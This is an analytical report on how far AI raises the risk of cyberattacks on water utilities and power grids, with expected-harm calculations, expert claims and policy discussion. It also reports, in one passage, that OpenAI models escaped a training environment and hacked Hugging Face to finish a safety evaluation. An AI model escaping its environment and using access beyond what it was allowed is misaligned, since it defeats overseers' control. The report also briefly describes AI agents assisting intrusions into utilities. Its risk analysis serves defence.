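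Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of AI helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts argued that more attempts require more equipment and raise the risk of being caught by the police. This reasoning fits criminals better than attackers protected by a government, so it shouldn't rule out a large rise in attempts against exposed plants.

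### The two attacks on electricity companies

In both infrastructure scenarios, a highly capable state organisation gets into an electricity company's office network, crosses into the control systems and cuts off power. Murray and colleagues made the target a smaller company in one scenario and a larger one in the other, to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger and better-defended targets.

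| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7–9 million |
| Power lines | 25,000 km | More than 230,000 km |
| Yearly revenue | $1–2 billion | $20–25 billion |
| Defences | Compliant on paper, vulnerable in practice | Strong but uneven |
| Customers who lose power | Tens of thousands | About 1 million |
| Expected harm with the AI of 2025 | Above the baseline | Above the baseline |
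| Expected harm with AI that solves every task | Higher again | Higher again |

The outage at the smaller company would last hours to days and affect hospitals, telephone networks and factories across several counties. At the larger company, 3 to 5 gigawatts of demand would disappear from the grid, and direct losses would total billions of dollars.

The simulated experts judged that the AI of 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with the sophisticated software attacks needed against the larger company. But they thought a model able to solve every benchmark task could probably carry out such attacks in the real world, which would raise the chance of success. If they are right, the risk could stay almost flat through several generations of models and then rise quickly once models reach that level of ability, so a small effect in the past would be weak evidence of a small effect in the future.

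The simulated experts expected that as AI improved, the number of attackers who tried the larger company would rise relative to the number who tried the smaller one, especially between the AI of 2025 and AI that solves every task. But they expected the number of successful attacks to rise less at the larger company than at the smaller one.

The baseline for both scenarios rests on judgement because no past attack matches either one. Murray and colleagues assembled the scenarios from parts of several incidents, such as the attempted blackout in Ukraine in April 2022 and the Colonial Pipeline attack. They model the attack in less detail than the ransomware scenario because outsiders rarely know how state teams work.

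The damage estimate also assumes that the attackers in both scenarios want to cause a harmful outage without provoking all-out retaliation. A country already at war might not hold back, and each attack could then do much more harm even without any improvement in AI.

Neither scenario covers a small waterworks. The "smaller" electricity company has about 300 times as many customers as Braham has residents. Murray and colleagues also excluded amateur attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic. That exclusion is reasonable for a protected substation, but not for a controller that has no password and can be reached directly from the internet. The models therefore leave out attacks like those of July 2026, the best-documented kind in the United States.

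### How far to trust the figures

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. They consider the results more useful for showing directions and priorities, and they published the figures so that experts could identify exactly where they disagree.

One reason for caution is that the risk models hold defences constant. They don't account for responses such as a utility disconnecting its controllers after reading about an attack. SaferAI left out such responses because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which seems likely for small utilities but less likely for large software companies. The risk models also assume that attackers can use an AI model's full capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by running an open-weight model.

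The results are also based on outdated AI. For the best models of autumn 2025, Murray and colleagues used scores of 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. The BountyBench score was probably too low even then, because the benchmark's public ranking did not include newer models. Scores were also rising fast. GPT-4o had solved only 12.5 percent of Cybench in May 2024.

Models have advanced a long way since the study, as their results on AISI's simulated networks show. These results don't convert into benchmark scores, but models that can take over a whole network unaided are probably closer to the study's imagined AI that solves every task than to its AI of 2025. Future models could add even more risk than that imagined AI. But once models solve every task, they all get the same benchmark scores, so the method can't estimate the risk added by further progress until someone links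 it to harder tests.

A more basic objection is that a detailed risk model may be unnecessary. A reader who commented on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that experts would give better estimates if researchers simply described an AI model to them and asked for the total yearly damage. Experts who think about the total can allow for things the formula omits, such as more attackers adopting a profitable method or defenders spending more as losses grow. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that only a detailed model shows where the risk comes from. The reader answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree on the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the answers, and the method hides that disagreement.

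Both approaches have merit, and analysts can use both by asking experts to estimate the factors and the total separately, then comparing the results. If the figure calculated from the factors is $20 million but the same experts expect $200 million, either the model has left out something important or the experts have not thought through what their total implies.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts to estimate the chance of one such overall outcome, at least one worm attack in 2026 that costs $10 billion or more. Worms are programs that spread by themselves, as NotPetya did. The experts' median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to help build such worms was widely available, and expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

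GovAI warns that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. The estimate also assumes that the ability is widely available. To calculate the risk for a particular year, an analyst would still have to estimate the chance that attackers have such AI.

### A worked example with exposed water controllers

The formula is simple enough to use without a simulation. The example below is about attacks on water controllers that anyone can reach from the internet. Its inputs are all invented, so only the arithmetic and the way the factors interact apply to real plants.

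| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $19.2 million | 3.84 |

The uplift is 3.84 and the marginal risk is $14.2 million a year. The success rate rises by only a fifth, so most of the added risk comes from more attackers making more attempts.

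Murray and colleagues divide the uplift in their own models by comparing the logarithms of the ratios, which can be added because the ratios multiply. In this example, the number of attempts per attacker accounts for about half of the uplift, the number of attackers for about a third, and the chance of success for about a seventh. A laboratory test that measured only the chance of success would miss most of the uplift.

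Now suppose that utilities take 90 percent of the reachable devices offline, and that attempts fall by the same proportion. The 640 attempts a year with AI become 64:

64 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $1.92 million

The risk with AI is then lower than the original $5 million risk without it. A 74 percent fall in attempts would be enough to bring the risk with AI back to $5 million. The uplift is still 3.84, because the same measure would also cut the risk without AI, from $5 million to $0.5 million. But the marginal risk falls from $14.2 million to $1.42 million, an improvement that the uplift alone would not show.

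The result depends on the assumption that attackers give up when a device goes offline. If they redirected half of the 576 blocked attempts to the devices still online, they would make 352 attempts in all, and the yearly harm would be about $10.6 million. That is still a large improvement, but it is no longer below the baseline. An analyst could check the assumption by seeing whether attacks on the remaining devices increase after others go offline.

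The number of exposed devices also limits how far the harm can grow. If attackers tried each of the roughly 1,900 exposed Rockwell sites in the United States once a year, with the same invented chance of success and damage, the cost would be:

1,900 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $57 million

Attackers could return to the same sites or look for other makes of controller, so this isn't a strict maximum. But an estimate of several billion dollars a year for this kind of attack would require many more targets or much more damage at each one.

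### A worked example with a regional outage

The same formula gives a much less stable answer for an attack that cuts power across a region. These inputs are also invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 3 | 4 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of success | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Damage per success | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $60 million | $320 million |

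An attempt rate of 0.2 means each attacker tries once every five years. AI raises the expected harm by $260 million a year, far more than in the water example, although attackers make fewer than two attempts a year and 99 percent of them fail.

The chance of success is the input that analysts know least about, because they have so few attempts of this kind to learn from. Changing only that number gives:

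| Chance of success with AI | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (no change) | $160 million | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | $320 million | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | $1.6 billion | 26.7 |

An expert might call all three values "very unlikely", but the highest gives an estimate of harm ten times that of the lowest. Errors in the other inputs matter less unless they are also as large as a factor of ten. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends mainly on the evidence about whether AI helps attackers overcome the particular obstacles to a regional outage, and answering that requires an understanding of how grids work.

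The problem remains when an analyst averages the estimates, because the highest one largely determines the average. If the analyst considers the three values equally likely, the average expected harm is ($160 million + $320 million + $1,600 million) / 3, or about $693 million, which is more than twice the middle estimate. The human experts' results in the ransomware scenario were skewed in the same way, with an average above the range that contained the middle half of the results.

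A yearly average of $320 million also describes this kind of risk poorly, because most years would bring no damage and about one in 60 would bring $20 billion. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. Here, the yearly chance of a $20 billion outage has risen from about 0.3 percent to about 1.6 percent, though the current figure could be as low as 0.8 or as high as 8 percent.

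### Checks on an estimate

Readers can apply six checks to any published figure for the risk that AI adds, including the ones above.

1. The estimate states what it compares. Murray and colleagues define their baseline as a world in which attackers' AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task. Without a definition like this, a threefold uplift might refer to all AI or to one new model.

2. It gives ranges as well as best guesses, and explains where they come from. A range of $9 million to $1.7 billion is awkward to use, but a single figure of $103 million would hide how little the experts know.

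3. It shows which inputs change the answer most. In the outage example, better evidence on the chance of success would be worth far more than a more accurate count of attackers. An analyst can find this out by changing one input at a time, as the table does.

4. It counts each effect once. Suppose AI lets an intruder try ten times to get into a plant instead of once. The analyst can treat these as ten attempts, or as one attempt with a higher chance of success, but doing both counts the same help twice. Murray and colleagues leave avoiding detection out of the ransomware model as a separate stage because the chances for the other stages already include it.

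5. It has a date for revision. The figures for the best AI in the SaferAI study were overtaken within months. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's tests, so an estimate that depends on what attackers can freely download probably needs revising about twice a year.

6. It makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. The water example predicts 384 successful attacks a year with AI and 100 without. If good records showed about 100 while attackers were using AI widely, the estimate would be in trouble.

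The last check is harder when disasters are rare. Even at the highest chance of success in the outage example, there would be a 45 percent chance of ten years without a regional outage, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against the estimate. The number of attempts is easier to test. The example's estimate is eight attempts in five years with AI and three without. If eight were right, investigators who could find every attempt would have only about a 4 percent chance of counting three or fewer. In practice they miss some, so even this test would require the near-miss records that Peterson has called for.

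## Testing the claim that AI enables grid-scale sabotage

In the invented example of a regional outage, changing only the chance that an attempt succeeds changed the expected harm tenfold. Experienced security professionals disagree about how much AI has raised that chance for real power grids. They are often arguing about two separate claims, that AI makes local attacks easier and that AI makes regional blackouts likely. Good evidence for the first claim may be only weak evidence for the second.

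### Who makes the claim

The boldest forecasts come from former US officials. In February, Axios' *The Big One* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack might look like. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps in one year or in five. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, feared that AI would help adversaries cut power and disable the backup systems, with tools powerful enough to "paralyze a country".

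At the Black Hat security conference in August, Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI predicted that autonomous AI would carry out systemic, destructive attacks and disable safety systems at critical sites. CBINEWS, which reported his remarks in Chinese, also reported that Brett Leatherman, an assistant director of the FBI, was very worried about cyberattacks on water plants or the grid turning into physical attacks.

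In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) offer a more developed argument. They accept that past cyberattacks mostly did temporary damage, but attribute this to the limits of human staff and argue that AI could let attackers strike faster than a country can repair the damage. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) makes the claim in its title and criticises military ethicists for concentrating on physical weapons and neglecting the danger of losing control of AI.

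Other warnings from the same months sound similar but are more modest. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters at Black Hat that industrial plants used to be protected because few people understood them. He said attackers can now have AI agents learn the systems for them, so groups just below the best state teams will get similar tools. His claim is about who can attack, not how far the damage would spread. Damore's *AI agents and cybersecurity threats dominate discussions at Black Hat* summarises reporting by The Register and describes a consensus that AI makes it much easier to find and exploit weaknesses in water and similar systems. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, told Axios that AI is "scaling existing weaknesses", not creating an entirely new risk.

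Some predictions about cyberattacks don't specify a blackout. The prediction in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) could come true through ordinary ransomware. *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, warned in August that AI could speed up attacks beyond defenders' ability to respond, but such a surge could happen without causing a regional outage.

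Several of these people have a commercial interest in the subject. Kellermann's employer sells security products, and Bahrami works for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for offensive hacking. Their arguments still need an answer, but the number of people repeating the warning is not evidence that it is right.

### Why a grid is harder to bring down than a plant

Town water systems are mostly separate from one another, so an attack on one usually doesn't affect the others. If attackers disrupt fifty towns instead of one, the harm is roughly fifty times as great.

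A power grid behaves differently because its plants and lines form one connected system, in which generation has to match consumption at every moment. Operators keep spare generating capacity ready in case a large plant fails. Automatic devices disconnect a faulty line before it damages neighbouring lines, and if supply still falls short, the system can cut off some customers to keep the rest connected. The grid therefore absorbs most local failures completely, but if the losses are too large for these measures, one failure may lead to others across a region. CERT Polska found that even losing all 30 of the attacked Polish farms would not have destabilised the grid.

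The number of compromised sites is therefore a fair guide to harm in the water sector but a poor one in the power sector. Four things have kept past attacks local: the grid's own protection, equipment that varies from site to site, attackers' need to understand the particular process they are targeting, and crews who can restore service by hand. AI has affected some of these more than others.

| Limit on scale | Has AI weakened it? | Best public evidence |
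|---|---|---|
| Varied equipment | Partly | Laboratory tests on unfamiliar controllers |
| Knowledge of the process | General knowledge, yes. Knowledge of a particular grid, unknown | Monterrey, laboratory tests |
| Protection and reserves | No sign of it | None |
| Manual restoration | No sign of it | An argument, without a case |

### Varied equipment

Power companies own equipment of many makes and ages, so what an attacker learns at one site may be useless at the next. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says there may be only 12 of a given system in the world. Studying one to attack a single target used to be a waste of effort, but Wieczorek says that with AI it takes "$3 and three minutes".

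*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the comparable published test, Forescout's experiment with two similar controllers. The final stage alone cost about 180 times Wieczorek's figure, needed an expert's help and ended with a ruined device. Wieczorek may have had an easier job in mind, such as working out what a manufacturer's update fixes. Even so, a few hundred dollars would not deter a criminal gang, let alone a state.

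Variety of equipment clearly protects less than it did. AI models coped with unfamiliar equipment both in *PLCBench* and in the Booz Allen test that Townsend describes. The nearest evidence from outside the laboratory is the official warning about Siemens controllers, which concerned a single manufacturer. Nobody has published a case in which AI helped an attacker handle many different makes at once.

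Some of the variety is disappearing for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the US energy regulator's 2026 audits found that affiliates and outside suppliers often hold combined control of several generating sites. The audits also found that companies had rated some shared control centres as low impact. A weakness at such a centre matters more than the same weakness at one wind farm because it can affect several sites.

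### Knowledge of the process

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that would-be saboteurs mostly lack an understanding of the machinery. It draws on the security company Kaspersky's list of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Kaspersky's researchers call many modern attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy". In one exception, an intruder destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer by changing settings in its refrigeration system, which engineers spent most of a week rebuilding.

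The intruder probably understood refrigeration, though Help Net Security goes too far in treating the damage as proof, since someone without that knowledge will sometimes break something by pushing enough settings to an extreme. A better example of expertise is fast16, sabotage software with core components from 2005 that covertly falsified the results of engineering simulations. Some of its triggers make sense only to someone who knows how nuclear weapons work. Very few organisations employ people with that knowledge, and those that do already employed them long before AI.

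In the Monterrey case, Claude recognised an industrial gateway that the attacker had not known about. That took knowledge of computer networks, but Claude showed no understanding of how the utility's water system behaved. Help Net Security therefore overstates what happened when it treats this as the first sign of AI supplying the missing knowledge.

Sabotaging a grid takes both general engineering knowledge and knowledge of that particular grid. The general knowledge is in textbooks and manuals, and AI can now explain it to anyone. Samuel Linares of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach that current models can guide a person who knows nothing about OT into doing very dangerous things. Knowledge of a particular grid includes how it is loaded, how its protection is set up and what its operators do in an emergency. Most of this is in company files or known only to the staff, so an attacker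 has to obtain it first. AI would then help to digest it, and might greatly shorten the 14 months that Sandworm spent learning to operate the Ukrainian control systems, though no public case tests this.

Kaspersky expects the distinction to weaken over time, because engineers are asking public AI models about problems at their plants, and the models' developers may accumulate that information. Nobody has shown that an attacker has obtained anything useful this way.

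### Protection and reserves

Grid operators keep power stations in reserve to replace any that fail. Ordinary faults rarely happen together, so operators plan for a limited number at once. An attacker can choose the timing and try to cause more failures at the same time than the reserves can cover. AI could only help with that attempt, since it can't reduce the reserves themselves. The attacker's control over timing is the best technical reason to worry about a blackout, and it applied equally before AI.

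Past experience is also becoming a less reliable guide because grids are changing. Britain's *Energy Sector Cyber Security Strategy* (DESNZ, NCSC, Ofgem and NESO, 2026) describes the country's energy system as reliable and resilient, but adds that it was not designed for rapid digitalisation and decentralisation, and that the new risks won't always lie with the largest companies. The main security rules cover only the most critical operators. Britain expects to add 30 gigawatts of offshore wind by 2030, along with many smaller sources and batteries.

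An attacker has to reach more sites to disrupt a decentralised grid, because losing any one small site matters less than losing a big power station. But small sites often have weaker security, and many may depend on the same supplier. If AI mainly increases the number of weakly protected sites one group can attack, a decentralised grid with shared suppliers could be more exposed to AI-enabled attacks than the centralised grid it replaced. The British strategy doesn't estimate the size of this effect, and there is no public evidence that AI has yet helped anyone overwhelm a grid's reserves.

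### Restoring power by hand

Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukrainian energy and communications at the start of the 2022 invasion were limited, and Ukraine recovered quickly. The researchers argue that if AI could keep up a faster campaign, repairable damage would in practice become permanent.

A simple calculation makes the idea easier to test. Let a be the number of sites attackers disable each day and c the number that crews can restore. If a is smaller than c, crews keep up. If a is larger, the number of sites out of service after t days is:

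(a − c) × t

As an invented example, if attackers disabled 30 sites a day and operators restored 20, 70 sites would be out of service after a week. AI could plausibly raise the number disabled each day, because agents can run around the clock and work on many targets at once.

The formula assumes that attackers never run out of sites, but manual restoration undermines that assumption. Once a crew has disconnected a substation from outside networks and is operating it by hand, a remote attacker can't disable it again, however fast the AI is. If only 200 sites were vulnerable, the attackers would run out of targets within a week, with about 67 sites out of service. The outages would be a serious disaster, but they would end on the tenth day, when crews restored the last site.

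Bahrami and colleagues' argument is stronger if attackers can break equipment. If crews could restore only 2 sites a day because they were waiting for replacement parts, restoring the same 200 sites would take 100 days. The most important question is therefore whether AI helps attackers cause lasting damage, and the public tests provide little evidence on that. *PLCBench*, for instance, did not measure damage to equipment.

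Operating by hand also requires enough trained people, which is hardest to guarantee when many sites fail at once. Steffenson, who manages research on cyber-enabled sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, urges operators to ask how they deliver a critical service and whether the assumptions behind it still hold. The US and Canadian governments have begun asking infrastructure companies how they would keep essential services running offline. The companies' plans could considerably weaken the case for concern, but only if crews have practised them.

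### The case for concern

The limits matter less if AI removes the shortage of skilled attackers. Bahrami and colleagues list the human bottlenecks: how quickly analysts can study targets, how quickly specialists can prepare tools, how many operations a team can run at once, and how soon it can replace a tool that defenders have learned to block. The Taiwanese intrusion, which used up to eight AI agents at a time, suggests that these bottlenecks have already eased for attacks on office networks, but nobody has shown the same for attacks on grid controls.

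Sabotage at many small sites is easier to imagine. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's sewer systems are surprisingly vulnerable to cyber attacks*, AI agents are ideal for repetitive work against many targets that each serve too few people to be worth a human attacker's time. The think tank complains that water is neglected in the debate because flashier targets such as the grid get the attention. Its argument is convincing, and it supports the claim about local attacks much better than the claim about blackouts.

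Local attacks can still add up to a great deal of harm. If attackers cut off water for a day in 100 towns of 2,000 people each, the total would be 200,000 person-days without water. The 2015 power cut in Ukraine caused at most about 56,000 customer-days without power, or roughly 140,000 person-days if each customer represents two or three people. Some of the former officials Axios interviewed similarly said that a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one.

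Open-weight models make any increase in risk hard to reverse. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, said at the August conferences that people should worry less about the most advanced models than about those already in circulation. For example, CBINEWS reports that University of Toronto researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 to build a self-spreading program that found known weaknesses in a test company network and adapted as it went. The network was office-style, so the test is not evidence about power grids. But a future open-weight model could help with grid sabotage, which is a reason to examine such models before release, even when the evidence of danger is weaker than a regulator would normally want.

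An outage could also happen without anyone deciding to cause it. General Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, told Axios that a state already inside another country's systems might trigger one by losing control of an AI agent. OpenAI has since disclosed that its models got out of a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to complete a safety evaluation. The threat of retaliation may deter governments, but it would not stop a malfunctioning agent. The agent would still have to get past the grid's protection, though, and if it reached the controls by accident, it would be more likely to stop one site than to black out a region.

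### The sceptical case

No publicly known attack involving AI has caused a local or regional power cut. Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the Black Hat conference that "the immediate challenge is not runaway AI" and pointed instead to old, unrepaired weaknesses. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the US, British and Canadian officials on the same panel agreed that AI had not yet caused a devastating cyber crisis, but expected AI to make attacks more destructive in the near future. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites other experts who think established security controls can largely contain AI agents.

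Getting access is also much more common than using it to change anything. In three months of 2025, the networking company Cato counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. According to Help Net Security, all the attempts to change anything came from a single machine. Some of the read requests may have come from researchers, and some may have come from attackers preparing for later. Still, if access alone were enough to cause harm, far more of the targeted devices should have been disrupted.

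States have been able to cut off power with cyberattacks for years. Sandworm did it three times in Ukraine, and Bahrami and colleagues report that Caracas briefly lost power to a cyber operation when US forces entered Venezuela. They don't attribute the outage to AI. The operation supported an armed attack by a much stronger country, which fits their observation that cyberattacks have worked in war mainly when the attacker was far superior. Russia relied increasingly on missiles and drones against Ukraine, a more equal opponent.

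If states already have the skill, AI adds less to their chance of success than it would to a novice's. But Hultquist is concerned about groups slightly less skilled than states, which may have less to lose from retaliation. AI could also let a state with one capable team run ten operations, even if the team got no better at any of them.

Motive still limits all of them. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios to expect an attack on a few targets or one industry, because using up the best offensive tools on everything "makes no sense". Matthew Rogers, who spoke on another panel at Black Hat, at least partly disagreed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he saw "a real desire and willingness to cause this impact at scale". Both could be right if a war made a government willing to use tools it had been saving.

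Someone who wants to black out an area could also use physical sabotage. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes two incidents in Germany in which saboteurs attacked electricity infrastructure with fairly primitive means. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* leaves out this kind of sabotage when it argues that cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to deny than physical attacks, and that only a handful of actors have the military power to carry out physical attacks. For a small group willing to risk arrest, sabotage may be easier than a cyberattack, even with AI's help.

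### How much the absence of cases reassures

A long period without AI-assisted blackouts would be reassuring, but the relevant period has been short. Models first completed AISI's simulated takeover of an office network in April 2026, about eight months ago. Suppose that such models had raised the rate of regional blackouts to one a year somewhere in the world. The chance of seeing none in eight months would be:

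e^(−8/12) ≈ 51 percent

At a rate of one blackout every two years, the chance of seeing none in this period would be about 72 percent. The absence of a blackout is therefore weak evidence against even rates that would alarm governments.

Preparation time weakens the evidence further. Sandworm took 19 months to prepare its 2015 attack. If a similar group had started in April 2026 and AI had halved the preparation time, its attack would come in early 2027. Eight months without such an attack is therefore consistent both with AI being no help and with AI helping a group that is still preparing.

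Failed attempts should be more common than successes, so their absence is more informative. If one attempt in ten succeeds, which is again an invented figure, one blackout a year would mean ten attempts a year, or about 6.7 in eight months. If a third of these became public in that time, the chance of hearing of none would be about 11 percent. There is no published case of an AI-assisted attempt to black out a region, which counts against a rate as high as one blackout a year. This evidence is weaker if news of an attempt takes many months to come out, as it did after the attacks in Ukraine in 2022 and Poland in 2025.

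Months without grid-scale sabotage are also evidence only about the models attackers had at the time. The risk could still jump with later models, as SaferAI's simulated experts expected for the larger electricity company. But rising test scores don't establish that the jump is near. In the tests where scores rose fastest during the year, models took over office networks, which doesn't affect the grid's reserves or repair crews.

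An analyst revising the invented outage example would have good reason to raise the number of attackers and attempts, but much less reason to raise the chance of success from 0.5 percent to 5 percent. That increase would require AI to have weakened the protection of the grid itself. The evidence is too thin to rule this out, so the range should include 5 percent as an unlikely upper value.

### What would change the estimate

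The observations below would affect the estimate for regional blackouts. They are more useful than another general warning because each concerns a particular limit.

| Observation | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With AI's help, a group with no industrial background changes the process at a well-protected power company | Raises it sharply | Process knowledge no longer protects the grid |
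| Attackers interfere with many power sites at once, on different makes of equipment | Raises it sharply | Variety has failed, and reserves may not cover the losses |
| New attacks keep a region without power after crews begin repairs | Raises it | Attackers are outpacing recovery |
| In a trial with active defenders and a realistic grid, people with AI cause spreading outages more often than people without it | Raises it | Direct evidence of uplift in the chance of success |
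| AI-assisted intruders keep entering power companies' offices but not their controls, while models improve | Lowers it | The boundary and the need for local knowledge are holding |
| Grid operators restore supply by hand, on time, in unannounced exercises | Lowers it | Damage would be shorter even if an attack succeeded |
| A state with strong AI and an open war against its neighbour still uses missiles to cut power | Lowers it somewhat | AI has not made cyberattacks the better tool |

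Other news should change the estimate very little. Finding AI-written code after a blackout would not show that AI made the blackout possible. A rise in attacks on small waterworks would matter a great deal to the towns affected, but it would reveal little about the grid, because those attackers don't have to defeat reserves or regional protection. A higher score on an office-network test adds little once models can already complete the task.

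Gradual improvements in defence could also change the risk without attracting attention. Wieczorek told Alspach that AI makes it affordable to design protection for a system of which only 12 exist. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the British intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the biggest emerging risk as a divide between organisations that can use AI for defence and those that can't. A large grid operator is more likely to be able to use it than a town with two public works employees. If so, AI could make local attacks more common while making a regional blackout no easier to cause, or even harder.

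## Deciding what to fix first

A utility that can't afford every improvement has to choose between repairs it has put off for years and defences against new kinds of attack. Fear of AI could distort that choice. The public might lose interest in dull problems such as default passwords. Governments and utilities might spend money on AI instead of repairs. Legislators might work on AI laws and never pass security rules for water plants.

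To show that worry about AI has displaced other security work, a critic would have to point to a repair, a grant or a law that would have gone ahead if people had been less worried. Neglect alone isn't enough evidence, because utilities left controllers exposed long before anyone worried about AI.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a closely related claim. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, such as biased decisions. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms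 in any case.

These results apply only partly here. Both kinds of harm in the experiments came from AI, so a headline about one might easily remind people of the other. A headline about AI may be less likely to remind them of a water pump with no password, since that problem has nothing to do with AI. People can also worry about both problems at once, but a town can't spend the same money on both. Someone may say in a survey that both problems matter and still vote to fund only one. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that public concern about one problem doesn't displace concern about the other, but weak evidence about budgets and laws.

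A closer test would use the people who make the decisions, such as managers of small utilities. Researchers could send each manager one of two warnings about exposed controllers, identical except that one mentions AI, and ask them to divide a fixed budget. Some months later, they could scan the internet to see which group had taken more devices offline. The warning that mentions AI might even lead managers to disconnect more of them.

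### The withdrawn water rule

The clearest example of a failed security measure is a US rule on water utilities. On 3 March 2023, the EPA told states that existing regulations required them to check the cybersecurity of OT during sanitary surveys (regular inspections of drinking water systems) or through an equivalent process.

Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the memorandum in April. According to the legal news site JD Supra, they argued that it was really a new rule, which the EPA had issued without the required public notice. Two water associations joined the litigation. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it on 11 October. Fox (2023), the head of the EPA's water office, gave the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* and encouraged states to continue the checks voluntarily.

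The other objections concerned cost and method. Opponents said that suppliers would have to pass the cost on to consumers, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) explains that national associations had already asked the EPA in January to drop the approach, which they considered ineffective and burdensome. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), one of the groups that sued, said it supported strong security measures but that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job," and it repeated this after the withdrawal (AWWA, 2023).

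None of these objections involved AI. ChatGPT had been out for only three months when the EPA issued the memorandum, and a dispute over procedure and cost is enough to explain the outcome.

The withdrawal may still have mattered for the attacks of July 2026. Drinking water utilities undergo a sanitary survey every three years, so nearly all would have been checked at least once in the 40 months between the memorandum and the attacks. Those checks might have exposed many missing passwords. But the associations had a point about method, since an inspector trained to examine wells and chlorine could easily miss a cellular modem that the utility doesn't know about.

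Efforts to set minimum security standards for water had stalled for most of two decades, mainly because lawmakers were reluctant to burden the smallest systems. *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) describes the latest attempt, a Senate bill introduced on 10 August. It would give the EPA clear authority to assess threats, make utilities fix the weaknesses it finds, and require evaluations at large utilities. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the relevant Senate committee, argued for more resources instead, because utilities "don't know what to ask for". *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities* (Shea, 2026) reports that state legislators were also working on stronger protections for local utilities in September.

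The next Congress could be a better test of whether AI crowds out other laws. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Starks (2026) predicted in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that both AI safeguards and cuts at CISA would be on the agenda. If AI negotiations took up the session and a water bill with enough votes ran out of time, that would be much stronger evidence of crowding out than anything that happened in 2023.

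### Staff cuts and uncertain grants

CISA lost much of its capacity just as the threat to utilities grew. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that the Department of Homeland Security had furloughed two-thirds of the agency's staff during a funding dispute. The agency kept its 24-hour operations centre and could still respond to imminent threats, but it suspended or delayed other work, including security assessments, training and exercises for local governments and private companies. The war with Iran began during the dispute.

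In that dispute, Democrats refused to fund the department unless Republicans agreed to change how it enforced immigration law, and a partial government shutdown followed. CISA had also lost staff in the federal job cuts of 2025. AI caused neither the shutdown nor the job cuts. An assessment in March might have found a forgotten modem before attackers did in July, but without a list of the cancelled assessments, nobody can say whether any of the affected towns would have been assessed.

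Grants for local security have been just as unreliable. Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 and required states to spend at least 80 percent of the money on local services. By 2026 the programme needed renewal, and StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* lists it among the federal programmes whose cancellation had left gaps. In June, state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million a year, roughly the earlier level, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). Restoring the programme was also state technology chiefs' top request to Congress in September, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (2026).

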